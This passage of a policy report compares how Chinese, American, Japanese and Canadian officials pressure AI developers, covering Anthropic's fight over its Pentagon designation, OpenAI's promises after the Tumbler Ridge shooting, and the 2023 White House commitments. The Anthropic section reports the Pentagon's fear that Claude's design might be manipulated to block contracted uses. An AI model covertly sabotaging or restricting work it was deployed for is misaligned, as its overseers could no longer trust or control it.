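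Chinese regulators have penalised both accounts and platforms over unlabelled AI-generated content. In February 2026 they announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April they punished three platforms over labelling, along with the individuals responsible. The measures included official inquiries, orders to correct the problem and warnings. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) does not treat the inquiries as a separate, earlier stage. Penalising a manager personally may change behaviour more than warning a large company would. The February totals count only the unlabelled items that regulators found, so they don't show how much went undetected.

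Outsiders can also see only part of how AI services handle personal data. In May 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for collecting personal data that users had not agreed to share or that the service didn't need, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). A tester can observe what data an app requests and sends from a phone, but can't see whether engineers use that data to train the next model once it reaches the company's servers.

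### The argument over AI companions

That last question caused a dispute in December 2025, when the CAC published draft measures on AI services that imitate human companions. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates a critique by Chen He, who manages data compliance at a Chinese securities firm. An existing standard let companies train models on users' conversations by default if users could reach the opt-out setting within four clicks. The draft required each user's separate consent.

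Chen expected AI companies to object collectively, because good training data is scarce and few users would agree if an app asked them directly. Such an objection suggests that companies expect the rule to bind them, since they would have little reason to lobby against a requirement they planned to ignore unless they thought inspectors might eventually check.

Ding expected the final version to be softer, as had happened before. The CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, required developers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate. The final version of those rules required only "effective measures" to improve the data's truth and accuracy. The original requirement was nearly impossible to meet because no one can verify every sentence in a dataset that large. But developers can meet the softer one largely with documents, which encourages the unused policies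 that the police later complained about. Officials also dropped a requirement that developers keep a blacklist of bad sources, which an inspector could have checked in minutes.

The final measures on companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the summary in 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), services may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, be designed to make users emotionally dependent, or collect or use more personal data than necessary. The summary doesn't mention separate consent for training, so it is unclear whether the companies won that argument.

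Alibaba and ByteDance shut down human-like bots in 2026, according to the newsletter *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. If they did so because of the measures, any user could see the effect. A company that keeps its companion bot and promises not to encourage dependence is much harder to check. A warm, attentive chatbot may be good design or a deliberate attempt to keep a lonely person talking. To tell which, an inspector would want the company's internal targets as well as its transcripts.

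### Dangerous capabilities

The known Chinese summonses and penalties over AI concern registration, security assessments, content, labels and personal data. None of those described here was about a model's ability to help build weapons or escape human control. Xiyu's blocking of viruses and phishing comes closest to the weapons concern, but the CAC mentioned it as a good example, not as a demand made in a summons. Officials may have raised such dangers in private.

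Statements by Chinese officials and developers to visitors in July 2026 fit the public record. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that the authorities still focus mainly on information security and on whether content complies with state rules. Developers generally treated safety as obeying those rules. Paul Triolo, who also attended, saw the beginnings of a change. President Xi Jinping had spoken about AI safety, and Chinese institutes were building serious tests for advanced models.

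Graylin cites reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that officials had met large technology companies for a different reason, to discuss restricting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Yet the heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models for download. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have been told yet, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right, even though anyone could see whether a model was available for download.

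A summons over a dangerous capability would need technical evidence that officials may not be able to demand. Triolo thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains and tests advanced models, may have the most technical skill in China to produce that evidence. But there is little public sign that the lab can legally require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its test results affect whether regulators approve one. The lab also develops models that compete with those of both companies.

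The filing system could supply part of what is missing, since it already makes companies assess a model before they offer it to the public. Regulators could add tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons to the existing tests for forbidden content. But companies have to file only when they offer a service to the public in China. A developer that used a powerful model solely inside its own laboratory, where a loss of control might well begin, would not have to file.

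## What law and politics allow Western governments to demand in private

American officials may urge a company, even rudely, to remove a post or stop selling a book, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening the company to get their way. Three Supreme Court cases show where persuasion becomes coercion and why victims of coercion often can't prove it.

### Books, guns and Covid-19

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) closely resemble a yuetan, though the commission worked by post. The book distributor Max Silverstein & Sons received at least 35 notices naming "objectionable" publications, including *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. In the notices, the commission thanked Silverstein in advance for cooperating and usually mentioned its duty to recommend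 prosecutions. The police received the same lists, and an officer would visit soon afterwards to ask what Silverstein had done. Silverstein cancelled orders and collected unsold copies from the shops.

Four publishers sued. Rhode Island replied that the commission couldn't punish anyone and that Silverstein had been free to ignore it. The justices disagreed, 8 to 1, according to MTSU's *Bantam Books Inc. v. Sullivan*. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," Justice William Brennan wrote. He also objected that the commission listed books without a hearing or any review by a judge, whereas a criminal court would have had to find a book obscene before punishing anyone for selling it. Rhode Island's attorney general admitted that some of the books weren't obscene.

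The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to the distributor, Silverstein. Silverstein would lose too little by dropping a few titles to bother going to court, while a publisher could lose its whole investment in a book. A small company that builds its product on another developer's AI model would be in a similar position to the publishers if officials pressed the developer to remove an ability.

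The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a private meeting in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. Some of it was illegal because it covered intentional crimes committed with guns. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, shortly after a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school. The NRA alleged that she offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. In April, Vullo published letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with the NRA.

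The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The test is whether an official's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider what powers the official has, what the official said and how the company reacted. Vullo's offer could count as coercion whether Lloyd's saw it as a threat or an inducement, and the fact that the violations were real did not excuse it. An official may still offer a company leniency for correcting its own violations, but not for helping to silence someone else. Chinese regulators might usefully have offered Ctrip leniency for correcting its violations.

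The third case concerned the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms. Two states and five users sued after platforms removed posts about Covid-19 and elections or made them less visible. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett quoted a White House official who had complained to Facebook: "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House staff had also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and the statute that protects platforms from lawsuits over users' posts.

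The justices never decided whether this was coercion. They ruled 6 to 3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning the right to bring the case. To get a court order against future pressure, the plaintiffs needed to show that a particular official would probably cause a particular platform to restrict one of them again. But Facebook had announced stricter rules on Covid-19 misinformation before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. One doctor's complaint concerned LinkedIn, which the White House had apparently never contacted.

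The healthcare activist Jill Hines had the best evidence, but by the time she sued in 2022, officials were contacting the platforms much less often. A platform might also keep a policy after the pressure that produced it had ended, and an order against officials would not reverse that policy. Courts can therefore do less to help users when informal pressure has lasting effects.

### Proving who caused the harm

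Suppose a platform removes 100 posts about vaccines in an ordinary week, and 130 in the week after a call from the White House. If nothing else changed, the call caused about 30 removals. The government has then suppressed speech, but none of the 130 users can show that officials probably caused the removal of their post, because the chance for each is only 23 per cent.

Silverstein's publishers avoided this problem because the notices named their books and the distributor testified about why it had withdrawn them. Few modern companies would give such testimony against their regulator. Ben Sperry concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) that challenging hidden pressure "just got a lot harder".

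A plaintiff who seeks money for past harm doesn't have to prove that it will happen again, but officials have "qualified immunity" from such claims unless it was clearly established that their conduct was illegal. When the NRA's case returned to the lower court, the judges gave Vullo this protection, citing the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and infringing the NRA's speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court let that decision stand in February 2026 (Foretek, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*, 2026), so the NRA could collect nothing from Vullo even though its case had established an important principle.

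It is even harder to sue federal officials for money. Congress has passed no general law allowing people to sue them personally for violating the Constitution, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to create such a claim for retaliation against speech.

Bills to fill the gap have tended to come from the party that doesn't hold the White House. In March 2023 the Republican-controlled House voted 219 to 206 to forbid federal employees to use their positions to censor lawful speech, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Democrats introduced a bill against official retaliation in September 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers. A ban would also have limited effect if nobody outside the conversation knew that an official had broken it.

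### A comedian and two apps

The Democrats were responding to the suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's show. On 17 September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chair of the FCC, complained on a podcast about the comedian's remarks on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and said that companies could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owns many stations that carry ABC's programmes, said it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it.

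The FCC could hardly have closed stations over a comedian's remarks. A threat to withhold approval of Nexstar's planned $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another broadcaster, would have been far more credible. Nexstar said it had decided alone, without talking to the FCC, so an outsider trying to prove coercion would have faced the same difficulty as the social media users.

ABC brought Kimmel back on 23 September, after protests from viewers, performers and some politicians, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who compared Carr to a mobster. Nexstar's stations resumed the show three days later. Carr's pressure had worked almost at once, but its effect lasted less than ten days. Viewers were able to punish ABC for complying only because Carr had made the demand in public.

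Apple's removal of ICEBlock lasted much longer. The app let people report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Apple removed it on 2 October 2025, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had demanded the removal that day. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued that December. Almost a year after the removal, Apple still maintained that safety concerns had required it, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). AppleInsider thought Apple would never have admitted giving in to the government. Safety and pressure could both have influenced the decision, and only Apple's managers know whether they would have removed the app without the demand.

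Two other people whose tools were taken down that month did better in court. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) describes a Facebook group that Kassandra Rosado ran for reporting ICE sightings around Chicago, and Eyes Up, an app from Mark Hodges's company. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had effectively threatened both companies with prosecution. The Miami Herald reports that he cited statements by Bondi and Kristi Noem, then head of homeland security, and called them "intimations of a threat". Alonso ordered officials to stop pressuring the companies while the case continued.

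The government settled in November. Rosado and Hodges's lawyers at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) reported that it had agreed to stop censoring the Facebook group and the app permanently (FIRE, *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*). By then both had been gone for a year, and the officials' promise doesn't oblige Facebook or Apple to restore them.

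The officials' public statements gave Rosado and Hodges much of the evidence that the plaintiffs in the social media case lacked. This creates a perverse incentive for officials to make demands quietly, because those who boast about them are easier to sue. Publicity usually makes regulators more powerful in China, but in the United States it also helps people who want to resist them.

### Testing, security and release

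All three Supreme Court cases were about speech, but most of what governments want from frontier developers concerns testing, security and the timing of releases. No court has settled how far the doctrine extends to AI models, though the cases suggest roughly the following.

| Official demand, backed by a threat | Likely protection under the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| Make a chatbot more favourable to the president | Strong, because officials are targeting a viewpoint |
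| Don't publish a model for anyone to download | Uncertain, because publishing software can count as speech |
| Let officials test a model for help with weapons before release | Weak, if safety is the real reason |
| Guard a model better against theft | Very weak |

The uncertainty in the second row stems from a dispute over encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that his source code was speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. The argument that code is speech may be weaker for AI models, because programmers read source code to learn from one another, whereas a model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

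The official's purpose can bring even the demands in the last two rows under the First Amendment. Vullo argued that she had targeted ordinary business relationships, which aren't speech, but the argument failed because the NRA alleged that she aimed to punish its opinions. Demanding security tests only from companies that had criticised the president would raise the same problem.

Otherwise, a developer would have to make the more ordinary argument that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them or acted without a sound reason. Such arguments work best against a formal decision, such as the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, and are of little use against a phone call asking a company to wait another month.

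### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had already tested some of these limits in a dispute over military use of its model, Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). After negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", which bars military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work.

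The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, it challenged a designation made under a military purchasing law. In Washington, it filed under a 2018 law that sends disputes over excluded suppliers directly to a federal appeals court, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first designation in March 2026. DW reports that she thought the government was free to stop buying Claude but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. She also found that the Pentagon had not shown that a company that insists on limits might later sabotage its own product. She ruled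 for Anthropic again in August, holding that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The Washington judges voted 2 to 1 on 25 September to uphold the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin and Katsas disagreed about much the same danger. They applied different laws, but they also differed over how far judges should trust the defence secretary. At a hearing in May, Katsas and the other judge in the majority had asked whether they could legally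 second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The September ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on military work. The August ruling protected Anthropic's business with the rest of the government. MeriTalk had described much the same division in April, after the courts' first decisions, so months of further argument had changed little in practice. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, and Anthropic was considering seeking further review of the September one.

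This case is a problem for supporters of talks backed by sanctions. The Pentagon made a clear demand, threatened a severe sanction and then imposed it, but Anthropic kept its two limits. The decision model can explain this only if complying would have harmed Anthropic badly, counting the harm to its principles and to its reputation among staff and customers. Anthropic also had unusual bargaining power because, according to DW, it was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. And it could hope that a court would lift the sanction, which weakens any threat.

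Lin's ruling relied heavily on Anthropic having complained in public. A developer that refused the same demand quietly could still have argued that the designation was arbitrary, but there would have been much less speech for the government to retaliate against. The law therefore gives an American developer a reason to publicise a private demand it intends to refuse.

### Japan's law on voluntary guidance

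Japanese law protects companies from informal pressure whether or not speech is involved. Japanese officials have long steered industries through "administrative guidance", which included the Bank of Japan's lending limits. In a 1985 case, Tokyo officials had delayed a building permit while urging a developer to reach an agreement with the neighbours. Japan's Supreme Court held that once the developer had clearly refused to cooperate, officials could not normally keep withholding the permit.

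The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 turned this principle into a general rule. Under Article 32, officials may achieve the aims of guidance only through voluntary cooperation, and must not treat anyone unfavourably for refusing. Article 34 forbids them to force compliance by hinting that they will use a licensing power they can't or don't intend to use, the sort of bluff that British water inspectors used on polluters. Under Article 35, officials must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible, and must normally put the request in writing if the company asks.

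Under amendments that took effect in 2015, an official who mentions a power to refuse or cancel a licence must cite the law behind it and explain why the conditions for using it are met. Companies can also ask an agency to stop some kinds of guidance they consider unlawful.

Under the Act, officials can still threaten sanctions they can legally impose, but they must do so openly. This fits the view that talks need real sanctions behind them, and it partly addresses Brito's complaint about arbitrary power. If a Japanese ministry asked a developer to delay a model, the developer could demand the request in writing and learn which law, if any, the ministry could use against it.

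The weak point is again proof, because a company that refuses in March and loses a government contract in September must prove that the refusal was the reason. If it expects to need the same ministry's approval many times, it may decide that the right to refuse isn't worth using. The Act probably helps companies most when they have little further business with the agency, like the builder in Tokyo who needed one permit.

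### What each system can do

Chinese regulators can require managers to attend a talk, tell them to remove lawful speech and discipline the staff responsible. An American official who did the same over a list of trending topics would risk a lawsuit. Chinese officials can also combine demands about content, data and security without worrying that an improper motive for one will jeopardize the others. If the CAC wanted a developer to withdraw a model the same day, the developer would be unlikely to persuade a court to delay the withdrawal.

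American officials are less constrained than this contrast might suggest. They can cancel contracts, delay approvals and restrict exports, and a court may take months to stop them, if at all. Rosado's group was offline for half a year before a judge intervened. For a developer that replaces its models every few months, such a delay could do as much harm as losing the case.

American and Japanese officials can make a believable promise not to retaliate, which their Chinese counterparts can't easily do. A developer will more readily admit a dangerous flaw to a regulator if a court can hold the regulator to its word. In theory, officials in these countries should therefore learn more from talks with developers. But the software companies that were afraid to ask the White House about its AI policy in June 2026 evidently didn't feel protected, perhaps because the law that restrains officials over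 speech restrains them much less over exports.

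## What AI developers promised when summoned, and what they kept

Canadian ministers had little legal power over OpenAI when they summoned it in February 2026. Canada's privacy law says companies "may" give the authorities personal information when they see a risk of significant harm, so OpenAI could decide for itself whether to call the police. OpenAI had no office in Canada, according to Global News, and the country's privacy commissioner has said that this makes foreign technology companies difficult to investigate. The ministers could threaten little besides a new law.

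### The summons to Ottawa

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. Some of them wanted to tell the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), but the company decided against it. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of them died at a secondary school.

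Four federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said afterwards that the ministers were disappointed the company had brought nothing more concrete. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said that if OpenAI didn't make changes "very quickly", the government would make them itself, according to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026).

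OpenAI had some reason to doubt this threat. Earlier attempts to regulate AI and online harms had died in Parliament in 2025, and Solomon had said in a speech that Canada would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". But Conservative and New Democratic politicians were attacking the government for moving too slowly, so a bill would probably not fail for lack of interest. Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, called summoning a company after a mass shooting "too little, too late" and thought ministers should blame themselves for the missing rules.

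### Four sets of commitments

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon two days after the meeting. The letter (O'Leary, 2026) mixes new promises with descriptions of what the company was already doing.

| Subject | What OpenAI said it already did | What it newly promised | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to police | Experts help judge difficult cases, and the criteria allow for users who don't discuss a target, a method and a time | To keep improving the criteria with the Canadian government and be transparent about referrals | Someone who can read flagged conversations and see what staff decided |
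| Contact with police | Nothing specific to Canada | Direct points of contact, at the ministers' request | The police |
| Users in distress | Directs them to support services | More local help when it knows where the user is | Any user in Canada, at least in simple cases |
| Banned users who return | Runs a system to detect them | Better detection, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for spotting violence | Someone with records of the accounts the system missed |

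The police contact is the clearest example of what the ministers obtained. It required little of OpenAI, and it would not have helped in June 2025, because a contact is useful only once OpenAI has decided to refer someone.

The looser referral criteria matter more, but OpenAI had adopted them "several months" before the meeting. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the banned account if it discovered it today. That raises the question of why nobody looked at the account again when the criteria changed. If staff had rechecked the accounts they had banned earlier in 2025, then by OpenAI's own reasoning they would have sent this one to the police, possibly months before the attack. (The letter gives no exact date for the change, and the police might not have been able to prevent the attack anyway.)

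The letter also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public and then gave to the police. The system for catching banned users who return had therefore failed in the case that prompted the meeting. OpenAI promised to strengthen it but didn't say by how much. A more useful promise would have included a test, such as creating 100 accounts that imitate returning banned users and counting how many the system catches. If it caught 60 before the changes and 85 afterwards, ministers would know that OpenAI had improved it.

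Solomon made a similar objection in Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026), complaining that the letter had no "detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort" and wanted a national threshold at which every AI company would have to report planned violence, with consequences for those that didn't. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argued that companies need enforceable duties to cover the gap between a promise and its implementation.

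### How many people to report

The ministers wanted a lower threshold for calling the police, but that isn't always better. Suppose that looser criteria lead OpenAI to refer 1,000 more accounts, and that one in 200 of the owners is planning an attack. The police get a chance to stop five people, but they have to find them among the 1,000, and the other 995 may get a visit over a short story or an angry outburst.

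In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that a lower, mandatory standard could harm privacy. He compared it to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email services, are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Mac's point is a good reason to change how the chatbot answers, but a weaker reason to report more users, since a mistaken report would harm privacy about as much in either case.

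A company under political pressure has a reason to report too many people, because ministers will hear about an attacker it missed but rarely about a harmless user it reported. The number of referrals would therefore be a poor measure of whether OpenAI kept its promise. A better measure would be how outside experts judged a sample of its decisions, including decisions not to refer.

### Altman's promises

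Solomon spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman by video on 4 March. As BetaKit pointed out, much of what Solomon then announced repeated the letter, including the police contact and the local support services. But Ernst, in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, quotes a statement from the minister that also contains new items.

The most important promise was that OpenAI would apply its new standards to conversations it had already flagged and report any it had missed to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), Solomon wanted the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. This would close the gap left when OpenAI changed its criteria, apparently without re-examining the accounts it had already banned.

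OpenAI also promised to give the government a full report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users and repeat violators, and to "assess how" it might include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviewed high-risk cases. It could keep this last promise without including any experts.

Solomon said that Altman had confirmed the review of old cases was under way. But OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm it to BetaKit, and the company declined to comment when Osman asked. Altman may well have agreed, but without a written statement from both sides, Solomon could overstate what OpenAI had promised and OpenAI could later understate it. Japanese law lets a company ask an official to put a demand in writing. The Ottawa case suggests that officials also need the company's answer in writing, in enough detail to show when the company has broken a promise.

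### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI said it had set up a direct channel to the police by late April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The RCMP could confirm whether the channel works. According to CKOM, Altman also apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police, as Eby had requested with Solomon's support. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

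There is less evidence on whether OpenAI kept the promises that would change which users it reports. The company says it has improved its detection of repeat violators, but it doesn't seem to have published error rates. Neither OpenAI nor the RCMP appears to have said how many old cases the company rechecked or how many it then referred, although those totals would reveal nothing about any individual or investigation.

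The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was supposed to provide an independent check. On 10 April Solomon said it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026). He promised that "we will get accountability". But on 30 April infonews.ca reported that he said the institute was still working with the company to obtain access. Solomon may have spoken too soon, or the institute may have found that it needed more than it had received.

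The institute doesn't appear to have published its report by early December. It may have given its findings to Solomon privately, since his March statement asked it only to advise his office. If so, the government might know whether OpenAI kept its word, but the public would have to rely on the government's summary. Even good access to protocols would show only what staff should do with a worrying conversation. Inspectors would have to read actual cases to learn what staff did.

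In September the American magazine Mother Jones described the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, including violent material from the second account. Solomon's office said he had not known about those specific conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions*). The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*). Still, the minister had negotiated over warning signs for seven months without seeing the most important examples.

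The police investigation may have prevented OpenAI from sharing the conversations more widely, so this doesn't prove that the company was hiding them. The talks also produced some information, including that the second account existed. But Mark Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones article, told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had declined to say whether its systems ever flagged that account. If the systems did flag it, the fault lay with the people or rules that decided what to do next. If they didn't, looser referral criteria would have made no difference, and only the promise to improve detection mattered.

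An inquest that British Columbia's chief coroner announced in March may produce an answer. It will examine the shootings and consider the role of AI. The province's attorney general said she hoped OpenAI would take part. The family of an injured girl has also sued OpenAI for negligence, and a court could order the company to hand over documents. The inquest and the lawsuit are slower than a meeting with ministers, but they depend less on what OpenAI chooses to disclose.

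### The law that followed

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) focused mostly on the bill's restrictions on children's accounts, but the bill would also regulate chatbots. Companies would have to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. A crisis protocol might require a company to call the police, or only to show the user a helpline number.

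The government was already working on online harms before the shooting, so the summons didn't create the bill. The shooting and the talks probably helped get chatbots included, since in April Solomon had still not said directly whether the legislation would cover them. A strict version of the enforcement pyramid doesn't easily explain why ministers legislated after OpenAI had cooperated, at least on paper. But C-34 applies to the whole industry, and a government can reasonably want a general rule even if one company has behaved well.

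By 5 December the bill was before a committee of the House of Commons, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. It would require large social media platforms and major chatbots to have safety plans that satisfy a new Digital Safety Commission, which could impose fines of millions of dollars. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the constitutional rights the bill may affect, including freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

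The commission doesn't exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative member of Parliament who said the government estimates it would need 12 to 18 months, or longer, to appoint the commission and issue its rules. OpenAI's letter took two days, but if the bill became law in March 2027, the commission would be ready between March and September 2028, or later, more than two years after the summons.

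The subject has also shifted, which happens more easily with a large bill than in a meeting. Parliament's most prominent dispute is over age checks, because platforms would have to exclude under-16s first and apply for an exemption later. The parties are also fighting over the definition of hate speech. Resolving these disputes won't settle when a chatbot company should call the police, which is what the ministers summoned OpenAI to discuss.

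### Grok's sexualised images

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Owen and Hayes, gave Canadian ministers a second reason to regulate chatbots. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Many posted the images on X, xAI's social network.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X in early January and gave it a few days to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image generation on the network to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Journalists who tested the new restrictions could still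 get some sexualised images.

The company changed its product within about two weeks, probably much faster than it would have acted on a demand it could satisfy with a letter. Anyone could ask Grok for such a picture and see what happened, and Ofcom already had the power to fine. Outsiders can't see OpenAI's referrals, and Canada had not yet created its regulator. The comparison fits the prediction that talks work best when outsiders can see the conduct and officials have a sanction ready. But several governments, advertisers and the public were pressing X at the same time, so the effect of Ofcom's first contact can't be separated from that of the other pressure.

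### The White House promises of 2023

The best-known promises AI developers have made to a government followed a much friendlier meeting. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris hosted the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House and told them they were responsible for making their products safe. In July those companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple did in 2024.

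The developers promised that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) They agreed to reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

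Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept these promises. They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little above half.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. A promise to protect weights against theft is expensive to keep and hard to check from outside, and the decision model predicts that companies will neglect such promises when nobody inspects them.

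However, the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well gets a zero if it says nothing about how, and security staff have good reasons to say little. A company could also score well with an impressive published policy that it ignores, and Chinese police found companies doing something like this when they inspected AI services in 2026. Inspectors would have to visit a company to find out whether it is careless or just silent, or an independent auditor would have to publish a verdict without revealing the defences.

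The 16 companies also have very different businesses. OpenAI trains frontier models, whereas Adobe mainly sells creative software and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Several commitments applied only to models more powerful than any available in mid-2023, so a company that never built one had fewer commitments to carry out. Its low score may be weak evidence that it would break its word.

A high score also cannot show that the White House changed anything, because the study has no earlier scores for comparison. In March 2023, before the meeting, OpenAI had published a long report on the risks of its model GPT-4, which outside experts had helped to test. In April, it began paying people to report security flaws. These steps count in its favour under the commitments, just as the referral criteria it had already loosened made its letter to Ottawa look stronger. A fairer test would score the same companies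 before and after July 2023, along with similar companies that made no promises.

At least one promise from May 2023 was easy to check, because it had a date and a place and reporters could attend. Several developers had agreed to let members of the public attack their models at a hacking conference in Las Vegas that August. They did, and more than 2,000 people took part. Keeping the promise required little of the companies and left them with no further obligations.

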